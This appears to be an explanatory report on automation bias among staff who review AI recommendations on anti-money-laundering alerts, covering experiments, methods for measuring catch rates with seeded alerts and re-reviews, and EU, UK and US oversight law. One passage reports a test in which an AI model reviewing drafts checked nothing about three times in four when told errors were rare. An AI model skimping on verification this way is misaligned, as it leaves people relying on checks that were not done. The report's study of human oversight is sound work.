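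The Commission's own short account of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), accurately reports that people were equally likely to follow either AI and that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. But it doesn't mention how seldom people followed either one, so a reader could easily mistake the study for evidence of blind obedience.

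The experiment has its own weaknesses. The professionals knew that only a few euros were at stake, and choosing who will add up numbers fastest isn't much like hiring. Participants also said afterwards that they doubted an AI could rate an applicant's interview, which was one of the things the experiment required them to accept.

### Following advice that fits

People may also follow a machine's advice only when it agrees with what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals they studied did this, but their measurements only partly support that conclusion. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one.

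Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested in the Netherlands for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants didn't follow an algorithm any more readily than a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in that sense. Participants did show selective adherence, regardless of whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. The selective pattern didn't appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants. They suggest that a recent national scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud, had made officials more careful.

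A reviewer who considers restaurants respectable and money-transfer shops shady could show the same pattern, accepting the AI's recommendation to close an alert about a restaurant but questioning an equally good recommendation to close one about a money-transfer shop. An overall agreement rate would hide this because it averages the two.

### Checking that makes a reviewer more certain

The failures described so far involve people who check too little. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people can become more confident in an AI's wrong answer after checking it. They studied how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. In both studies, participants knew that the AI was usually but not always correct.

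In one study, 192 online participants answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for each of the two possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

In the other study, participants read a long answer from the AI and then researched the question online. Afterward, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a research guide that the AI had written, but this didn't help overall either.

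This could happen with an alert. A reviewer reads that the customer owns a restaurant and that the AI recommends closing the alert. Wanting to be thorough, the reviewer searches for the restaurant and finds its website, its menu and 200 positive reviews. All of this information is true, but none of it shows where the $36,000 in cash came from. After twenty minutes of work, the reviewer is more confident in the wrong decision. The till records could have changed that decision, but a reviewer looking for confirmation has no particular reason to ask for them.

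Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success of people working with the model might have come from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

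Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest in tasks that involved making decisions. When people were better than the AI, however, the combination did better than either alone. The experiments published in 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

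A level 1 reviewer who has only the information the AI was given may therefore have little to add, however hard they try. A colleague who has met the customer or can phone the branch can add information the AI didn't have.

### Experts doing their own work

Most of these participants were new to their task, so their results may reveal little about how trained staff behave. In a 2025 survey, Ziadeh and Knoche grouped studies by type of participant. They counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't.

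Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Two more studies used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. Three tested experts on a realistic task from their own field and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on their own kind of work.

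This is encouraging for compliance teams, but the evidence is weak. The groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so at least one was probably put in the wrong group or counted twice. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging past events, and people rely on a machine more when a task is hard. Small studies that found no bias may also have had too few participants to detect it.

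The pathologists were also experts judging a familiar kind of image, and they did show automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. If a reviewer feels sure of their decisions, a manager would need to know whether that confidence comes from the reviewer's own knowledge or from the AI's output matching their judgment.

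In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey were less optimistic about experts, concluding that automation bias affects them as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Expertise may even contribute to the bias, according to a plausible but untested argument by Leigh Coney, a consultant whose work American Banker describes. Coney argues that experts learn to judge a document quickly by whether it follows the expected pattern, and a language model almost always produces the right structure and a professional tone, whether or not the content is correct.

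These findings are less contradictory than they look. Experts' knowledge helps them notice mistakes when they have a reason to examine the case. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people tend to ignore the AI when the evidence is extreme and rely on it most when the evidence is mixed. An experienced investigator may therefore be hard to mislead about an obvious launderer or an obviously legitimate restaurant but still follow the AI on doubtful alerts, where the firm most needs a second opinion.

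### What carries over to compliance staff

None of the experiments above had compliance staff clear a live queue of alerts. The two tests with three fraud analysts came closest, but their results conflicted. Gerlings and Constantiou interviewed investigators who worked on real money-laundering alerts, but interviews can reveal concerns about bias and can't measure the bias itself.

In some respects, compliance staff should do better than the average participant. They know the rules, and they sign decisions that an examiner may read. A level 2 investigator with a few complicated cases a week is much like the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, while a contractor working through hundreds of alerts of the same type is more like the online workers and shares their incentive to finish.

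Accountability also affects how reviewers handle doubtful cases. They will escalate them if they fear blame for missing a launderer, or close them if they fear missing a quota, but neither fear makes them read the evidence more carefully.

Feedback is probably the largest difference. A pilot who follows a faulty instrument usually discovers the mistake within minutes, but a reviewer who wrongly closes an alert may never discover it. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that without knowing the outcomes, they couldn't judge the AI's performance or their own.

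The invented firm shows how rarely reviewers might learn of their mistakes. Its 40 reviewers handle 25 alerts each per day, and the AI wrongly recommends closing ten alerts a day across the whole team, so each reviewer sees one of these about every four working days. Suppose that reviewers approve half of them by mistake, and that one mistake in 20 later comes to light, perhaps through a police inquiry. Each reviewer then hears about such a mistake once in 160 working days, or about every eight months. In the meantime, the reviewer handles 4,000 alerts with no sign that approving the AI's closures was wrong. Even a diligent, skeptical reviewer could conclude from this experience that the AI can be trusted.

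The experiments were too short to show how automation bias changes over months of work. Beck and colleagues' participants saw ten tables, and the JRC's professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants. Over a longer period, the bias may grow as the AI keeps appearing to be right, or reviewers may learn where it tends to fail.

For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34.21%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27.19%), a skills gap (21.49%) and "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without permission (17.11%). Judging by the percentages, 228 people probably answered, and 78 of them chose automation bias, 16 more than chose incentives.

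The Wolters Kluwer survey recorded the opinions of mostly senior respondents, including many directors, vice-presidents and executives. It didn't measure how often anybody in their banks approved a wrong recommendation. The two leading answers also overlap. Elaine Duffus, a specialist at the company, told American Banker that she had expected skills or incentives to come first, and that staff whose bank rewards them for speed will probably defer to the AI. A respondent who had seen that happen could have chosen either leading answer. Alert fatigue wasn't among the four options, so the survey can't show whether bankers consider it a smaller problem.

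## How to tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement

A bank that worries about automation bias needs to know how often its reviewers approve wrong recommendations. It can't easily find this in its files, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked the alert.

### What the check could have changed

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without a check that could have led to a different decision. To apply this to a particular approval, suppose the recommendation had been wrong and ask whether the reviewer would have acted differently. If so, the agreement was justified, however quick it was. If not, it was a rubber stamp, even if the recommendation happened to be right. (Some laws ask a related question, whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, and have their own tests for it.)

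An expert in sanctions screening might take five seconds to approve closing an alert because the customer is 47 years younger than the sanctioned person with the same name. She would keep the alert open if the birth dates matched, so her check is real. But it cannot reveal a typing error in the customer's birth date. A check catches only some kinds of error, so a firm has to decide which ones it expects its reviewers to catch.

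A slow reviewer who never disagrees with the AI is harder to judge. Suppose he spent 15 minutes on each alert last month and approved all 500 recommendations. If the AI gets 3% of them wrong, he probably approved about 15 wrong ones despite the time he spent. But if he handles only simple alerts, on which the AI is almost never wrong, there may have been nothing to correct. His manager then can't tell what he would do with a wrong recommendation until he gets one.

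Some reviewers spot the AI's error but can't act on it. If a firm's procedure doesn't let reviewers overrule the AI or pass the alert to someone who can, every approval is a rubber stamp, because nothing the reviewer finds can change the outcome. The fault is in the procedure, so telling reviewers to read more carefully won't help. A level 1 reviewer who can't file a report but can send the alert to level 2 has enough authority.

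This problem may be common. For *Risk Recalibrated*, Evotix and What Works Institute surveyed 135 leaders in workplace health and safety, and 59% said their organisations used AI outputs for safety decisions. Of those, 97% said a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but only 44% said reviewers had explicit authority to disagree and document it. Reviewers at the other organisations may still be free to disagree in practice. Evotix is also a vendor in this field.

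### Why the agreement rate can't settle it

The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers approve. Suppose the invented firm improves its AI, so that only 2% of its recommendations are wrong. In ten working days it makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Here is how four reviewers would do if each handled all of them:

| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Wrong recommendations overturned, of 200 | Right ones overturned, of 9,800 | Correct decisions after review |
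|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 200 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Overturns 200 at random | 98% | about 4 | about 196 | about 9,608 |
| Overturns 40, all of them wrong | 99.6% | 40 | 0 | 9,840 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 9,800 |

The best and worst reviewers in the table have the same agreement rate. A manager who told staff to disagree with 2% of recommendations, to prove they were paying attention, might get the result in the second row, which is worse than having no reviewer.

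Two other rates separate these reviewers. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, which is 100%, 2%, 20% and 0% in the four rows. The wrong-override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns, which is 2% for the random reviewer and zero for the others. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *C* the catch rate and *W* the wrong-override rate, the agreement rate is

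$$A = 1 - eC - (1-e)W$$

so many combinations of *C* and *W* give the same *A*. The agreement rate does set a ceiling, though. Every caught error is a disagreement, so the catch rate can't be higher than $(1-A)/e$. With 99.6% agreement and a 2% error rate, it is at most 20%. A firm that knows roughly how often its AI is wrong can therefore use a very high agreement rate as evidence that reviewers miss most errors. A lower rate doesn't show that they catch them.

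The firm should also calculate the catch rate separately for needless escalations and wrong closures. With the AI described in the previous section, its reviewers face 20 needless escalations and 10 wrong closures a day. A reviewer who corrects all 20 escalations but approves all 10 closures misses every case that matters, yet still has a respectable overall catch rate of 67%.

### Seeded test alerts

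The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to add test alerts to the queue that have known answers but wrong recommendations. A firm could copy a settled case, change the names and figures, and count how many reviewers overturn the recommendation. Test alerts with correct recommendations give the wrong-override rate. The firm has to reveal each test soon after the decision, or someone may report a fictional customer to the authorities.

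*EduPanel* (2026) measured both rates among experts checking an AI that evaluates teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers of the 10,000 recommendations above would catch 88 errors but overturn 980 correct recommendations, which the 44% catch rate alone doesn't show.

In that study, a "catch" meant that the expert disagreed with the AI's output. The experts revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%), though some may have had no reason to revise because their own rating was already right. But in an alert queue, if a reviewer notices an error and still approves the recommendation, the error still goes through, so a firm should count the decisions that changed.

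#### How many test alerts a firm needs

If the true catch rate is about 20%, the number of test alerts needed to estimate it to within 8 percentage points, at 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.08^2} \approx 96$$

The invented firm could collect that many in a month by seeding five alerts a day among its 1,000. If reviewers overturned 19 of the 96, the team's catch rate would probably be between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

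Measuring individual reviewers takes many more test alerts. At one test alert per reviewer per day, reaching the same precision for each of the 40 reviewers takes 96 working days and adds 40 alerts a day for reviewers who already have no time to spare. Even then, if one reviewer caught 20% and another 30%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Which errors to plant

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors a firm seeds. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues described earlier, people caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers but only 31% of the figures that broke the definitions. A firm that seeded only the first kind would report a catch rate of 82%. If four in five of its AI's real mistakes were of the second kind, the true rate would be about 41%.

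Missing information may be the hardest error to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. The study didn't test human reviewers, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. But people probably have trouble with omissions too, so a useful test alert might be the restaurant owner's record with the $20,000 transfer to the new company removed.

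Planting too many errors can change the behaviour the firm is trying to measure. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed drafts that contained either no defect or one wrong figure, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. When the experimenters told it the real error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, and at 2% it checked nothing about three times out of four. The test doesn't directly show what people would do, but they might well look harder too if they expected more errors. A catch rate measured during a month of heavy seeding may therefore be higher than in an ordinary month.

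### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

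Projected threats serve purposes beyond measurement: they make targets more common, which counters the tendency to miss rare ones, and they give screeners regular feedback, which real threats almost never provide. An airport that runs the system permanently therefore benefits from the way the test changes screeners' behaviour.

The hit rates are high, averaging 88% at the European airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied and about 80% to 90% in earlier studies. The usual objection is that screeners learn to recognise the tests, and an ethnographic study by Bassetti reported that they recognise some of them because the images look artificial. A screener could then score well by looking for signs of a fake, but miss a real gun because it has none.

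To find out how many images look fake, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible faults, such as a bomb that seems to float or an object that passes through the heel of a shoe. They said 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag or suitcase.

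Recognising obviously fake images can account for only a small part of the hit rate. Even if screeners spotted all of the 34% because they looked fake, they must have detected 54 of the other 66 images in every 100, or 82%, to reach 88% overall. The raters also had an hour's training and unlimited time, so they probably noticed more faults than they would at work. However, an image that looks realistic may still show a threat that is easier to find than one a real attacker has hidden.

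Compliance teams would find it harder to disguise their tests. A projected gun only has to look real for a few seconds, but a reviewer may spend 20 minutes on an alert, search for the customer's company online and discover that it doesn't exist. The screeners were also looking for threats themselves rather than checking a machine's recommendation, so their 88% catch rate is weak evidence of how well alert reviewers would do.

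### Re-reviewing real alerts

Seeded alerts cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant. To learn about the AI's real errors, a firm can have a second reviewer decide a random sample of closed alerts again. The second reviewer shouldn't see the AI's recommendation or the first decision, since either could influence the answer.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI systems that make clinical decisions, shows how to organise this. The researchers sampled 150 events in which the oversight process had responded to an AI error. They drew the sample from separate groups of events and weighted each sampled event by the number of events it represented. Each annotator rated 45 events without seeing which system or form of oversight they were judging, in a rotation that gave every event about three ratings.

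A compliance team could use the same weighting to focus its re-reviews on doubtful alerts. If it re-reviewed one in 10 closures where the AI was unsure and one in 100 of the rest, each mistake found in the first group would count as 10 and each mistake found in the second as 100.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts in economics or quantitative social science assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted research without knowing which process had produced them. Their average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Compliance reviewers might do better on simple alerts, but even a small error rate matters when real mistakes are rare. If 1,000 closed alerts include five wrong closures, and the second reviewer spots all five but also objects to 3% of the good closures, there will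 be about 35 disagreements. Only one in seven involves a real mistake, so a senior colleague has to settle each disagreement.

A firm can estimate its catch rate from such a sample. In 20 working days, the AI with the 3% error rate recommends 18,800 closures, of which 200 are wrong. Suppose the reviewers overturn 100 of these. The firm samples 1,000 of the 18,700 alerts they closed and confirms five mistakes, which suggests about 94 among all of them:

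$$\text{catch rate} \approx \frac{100}{100 + 94} \approx 52\%$$

This estimate is very rough because it rests on a count of only five. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 77%, even though re-reviewing 1,000 alerts takes all 40 reviewers more than a day. With only 96 seeded alerts, the margin would be about 10 points either way. Seeding is therefore more precise than sampling, but it measures how well reviewers catch artificial errors rather than real ones. If a firm uses both methods and the results conflict, its test alerts are probably too easy or too hard.

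The sample also has to count wrong decisions, not failed quality checks like those in the Coinbase audit.

### Weaker signs

Many firms probably don't measure any of this. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) reports a survey of 261 of its clients and members of a compliance professionals' society. About 60% of firms had people review AI outputs on an ongoing basis, but only 38% had a formal programme to test or validate them. Such a programme may not test the reviewers, so the share of firms that know their reviewers' catch rate is probably even smaller. Firms that don't know it have to rely on indirect signs.

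A very short approval time shows that the reviewer didn't read the whole alert, but the decision may still be right. A long approval time is even less informative, since the reviewer may have left the alert open while doing something else.

A log of opened documents is better evidence. If the only sign of trouble in the restaurant owner's file is in the card takings, and the reviewer never opened them, the review could not have changed the decision and was almost by definition a rubber stamp. But an opened document may not have been read, and reviewers will more often open documents without reading them once they know that somebody counts the clicks.

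Copied rationales can come from either rubber-stamping or justified agreement. A reviewer who writes "different date of birth" on 200 sanctions alerts may be right every time. The note is more suspicious if it repeats the AI's summary and adds nothing from the underlying documents. A firm could test for this by putting a harmless false detail, such as the wrong opening year for the account, in the summary of a seeded alert and checking whether the reviewer's note repeats it.

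Managers worry most about a falling number of overrides, but it can mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers are catching a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the firm's reviewers used to correct 15 of the AI's 30 daily errors and now correct five. If the AI now makes only 10 errors a day, they are still catching half of them. If it still makes 30, their catch rate has fallen from 50% to 17%. Seeded alerts of constant difficulty would distinguish the two cases, because the catch rate on them would fall only in the second.

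These signs cannot replace a measured catch rate, but they can help a firm decide which closed alerts to recheck. For example, a firm could sensibly sample heavily from alerts that a reviewer closed in ten seconds with a copied note and without opening any documents.

### Skipped checks and regulatory fines

A survey published in autumn 2026 suggests that compliance teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that don't (Hodge, "Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report", *Compliance Week*, 12 November 2026).

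*Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) appears to draw on a survey by Enhesa, which uses AI in the regulatory monitoring it sells. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) names Enhesa as the source of a study with the same theme. Wright describes the respondents as sustainability leaders and compliance, legal, and health and safety staff at multinational companies. About 40% of compliance teams said they always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

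EHS Today's headline treats the link as cause and effect, but the survey can't establish that. Understaffed teams, for example, may both skip checks and break more rules. Imagine 200 companies in which checking AI output makes no difference to fines:

| | Companies | Skip checks | Fined, whether or not they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understaffed | 80 | 70 | 40% |
| Well staffed | 120 | 10 | 10% |

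Of the 80 companies that skip checks, 29 (36%) are fined, compared with 15 (12.5%) of the 120 that check. Companies that skip checks are 2.9 times as likely to be fined, although skipping the checks caused none of the fines.

Company size could have the same effect, since a company operating in 60 countries has more rules to break and more reason to ask an AI about them. The answers are also self-reported, and people who admit to skipping checks may be more willing to admit to a fine. A fine could also have come before the company started using AI. Better evidence would come from tracing individual fines to the AI's advice and asking whether an expert would have noticed the mistake.

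In TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, Enhesa's chief executive argues that an AI may name the correct law but miss an amendment or a second rule, and that such an answer passes review because it is technically correct. This is plausible, though it is also an argument for buying a specialist's data. If the most expensive errors do get past reviewers, checking would prevent fewer fines than the threefold figure suggests.

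The survey also compares teams that check AI answers with teams that don't, but it doesn't measure how well they check. A team that glanced at every AI answer and approved it could truthfully say it reviewed them all.

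## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Data-protection and AI laws sometimes require a person to take part in a decision, to protect people from decisions that go against them, such as the loss of a bank account. Anti-money-laundering law requires firms to investigate their alerts, to protect the public from crimes the firm might overlook. The mistake that matters most in an alert queue is wrongly closing an alert about a launderer, which harms the public but not the customer. The laws that deal most directly with human review therefore often don't cover this mistake.

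### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. According to the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise such decisions to monitor for fraud and tax evasion.

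Closing a customer's account would probably be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing an alert would not, because nothing happens to the customer.

The rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data-protection authorities said in guidelines of 2018 that a firm can't escape it just by having an employee click to approve each decision. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Two courts have since looked at what this means in practice.

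The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which gave a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay a loan. The bank refused her the loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held (case C-634/21) that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

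Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. Suppose a vendor sells a firm a risk score for customers, and the firm closes the account of nearly everyone who scores above 90. The score may then legally count as the decision, even though an employee signs every closure.

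"Almost all cases" describes an agreement rate, so a firm with a very accurate score would need other evidence that its reviewers check the cases.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' involvement in deactivating drivers' accounts was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software found signs of fraud. The company said that its risk team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, partly because Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge those employees had.

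The ruling suggests that firms can't rely on a second signature alone. Two people had supposedly agreed on the decision about each driver, but Uber couldn't show that either had done a real check.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions, and its duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer (the firm that uses the system) has separate duties under Article 26.

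The official text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output (automation bias), particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. They must be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system.

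Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation for why the Act names only that one. It doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment ignored good advice nearly half the time. One possible reason is that the legislators considered wrongly obeying a machine worse than wrongly overruling it.

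If so, providers have an incentive to design systems that encourage objections, perhaps by showing a reason for doubt beside every output. That could be harmful in an alert queue where most of the AI's recommendations are right.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 does not set a minimum time for a review.

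The Act specifies a number of reviewers in only one case. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, explains that two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It isn't enough for one person to decide and another to countersign. There are narrow exceptions, including for some police and border-control uses.

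Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a trained and authorised reviewer might still rely so heavily on a score that the result counts as an automated decision under Article 22.

#### The delay until December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include credit scoring and staff monitoring.

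Systems already on the market by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider can keep selling the same product. A private firm could buy an older tool in 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The exemption is less likely to last for AI software whose maker keeps changing the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

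### Many alert tools are not high-risk

A compliance team needs to check whether its software is on the Annex III list at all. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the list, and many compliance tools appear to fall outside it:

| Tool | Position under the draft | What could make it high-risk |
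|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering monitoring | Not high-risk | It is also meant to assess a person's creditworthiness |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exempt from the entry on credit scoring | Fraud detection is not its main purpose, and it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Staff monitoring used only to meet a legal duty | Not high-risk | The firm also uses it to judge employees' performance or behaviour |
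| Search for breaches of the firm's own workplace rules | May be high-risk | – |
| AI that rates reviewers on their speed or quality | Probably high-risk | – |

The draft's example of monitoring under a legal duty is logging transactions to comply with market-abuse rules. The exemption presumably also covers software that searches traders' messages for the same purpose. But if managers use the software's alerts in annual appraisals, the firm loses the exemption.

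Oddly, the software that raises the invented firm's money-laundering alerts would not be high-risk, but an AI that ranks the firm's 40 reviewers by alerts closed per hour probably would be (last row of the table). The draft explicitly includes the number of completed tasks and the speed of output as measures of performance. An AI that gives the most interesting cases to the reviewers with the best records would raise the same issue, because the high-risk uses also include allocating tasks according to a worker's behaviour, though not by availability or a required qualification.

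Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a listed system. A provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people, and human involvement may help to show this. In the draft's example, an AI that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt if the official has to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a system that selects applications for closer examination is high-risk even if an official makes the decision to forward them, because the system's assessment is a decisive step.

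Laux and Ruschemeier see a weakness in this exemption. Providers assess for themselves whether it applies, and no authority checks beforehand. Someone with automation bias may rely on the summary even if they are required to read the reports, but the Act's safeguard against that bias doesn't apply because the exempt system isn't classed as high-risk. They suggest that providers should have to check for automation bias before claiming the exemption.

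The guidelines could still change. The European Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion document, states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

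For tools outside the high-risk category, the main duty affecting the reviewer is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to every provider and deployer. It used to require them to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

### The EU's new anti-money-laundering rule

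The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) has its own clause on human intervention. It applies to banks and most other covered firms from 10 July 2027. Article 76 allows firms to make decisions through automated processes, including AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to:

- start a business relationship with a customer, refuse one or end one;
- carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for a customer;
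- increase or reduce the checks the firm makes on a customer.

The reviewer's job is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. Customers can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

If the invented firm's AI closes the restaurant owner's alert, Article 76 doesn't require anyone to review that decision. A person must be involved if the firm responds to the alert by ending the relationship or reducing its checks on the restaurant.

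Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful" or mention the reviewer's competence, authority or time. The Regulation is stricter about records. When a firm assesses whether activity is suspicious, it must keep a record of the information it considered and the result, even if it decides not to report it. A file on the restaurant owner that says only "cash deposits are normal for this business" might not be enough, though it is unclear how much detail a quick level 1 closure will need.

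### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules the country inherited from the GDPR. Since February 2026, firms have generally been allowed to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

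The Act also makes explicit that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, gives more practical detail. Under the guidance, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should consider all the available input data as well as other relevant factors. Reading only the 25-word summary of the restaurant owner's alert would not meet that last standard, but a reviewer with the full record and time to open the linked documents could meet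 it.

### Alert protocols in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its anti-money-laundering rules concentrate on how a firm runs its alert process.

New York's Part 504, a state regulation for banks and money transmitters, is unusually specific. In its order against Coinbase, the New York State Department of Financial Services summarises what a monitoring programme must contain. The firm needs written protocols that set out:

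1. how it will investigate alerts;
2. how it decides which ones lead to a report or other action;
3. which departments and individuals are responsible for that decision;
4. how it will document the investigation and the decision.

The firm must also document and test its detection rules and thresholds, and keep reassessing whether they are still relevant. Part 504 calls for qualified people to review alerts and for periodic training. Each year the board or a senior officer must confirm that the firm complies, so responsibility for the programme extends well above level 1.

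A firm could allow reviewers 30 seconds per alert without breaking any stated minimum. The regulator could still argue that the programme fails the general standard, which requires it to be "reasonably designed" to detect suspicious activity. The firm can't know in advance how short a review would prompt that argument.

Federal agencies have relied largely on guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The guidance concerns the people who test a model, not the reviewers who handle its alerts. Such analysis would still help a bank whose software misses a type of laundering. In a 2018 joint statement, the banking agencies and FinCEN encouraged banks to experiment with AI and said that a failed pilot programme would not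 in itself bring supervisory criticism.

The October 2025 federal guidance only encourages banks to document a decision not to report. From July 2027, a bank that operates in both Europe and the United States may therefore have to keep a record in its European offices that it would not have to keep in its American ones.

### What the rules specify

| Rule | Minimum time | Competence | Authority to disagree | Record |
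|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | In regulators' guidelines | In regulators' guidelines | No specific record of the review |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | No | Yes | Yes | Automatic logs |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | No | Not specified in Article 76 | Not specified in Article 76 | Yes, including decisions not to report |
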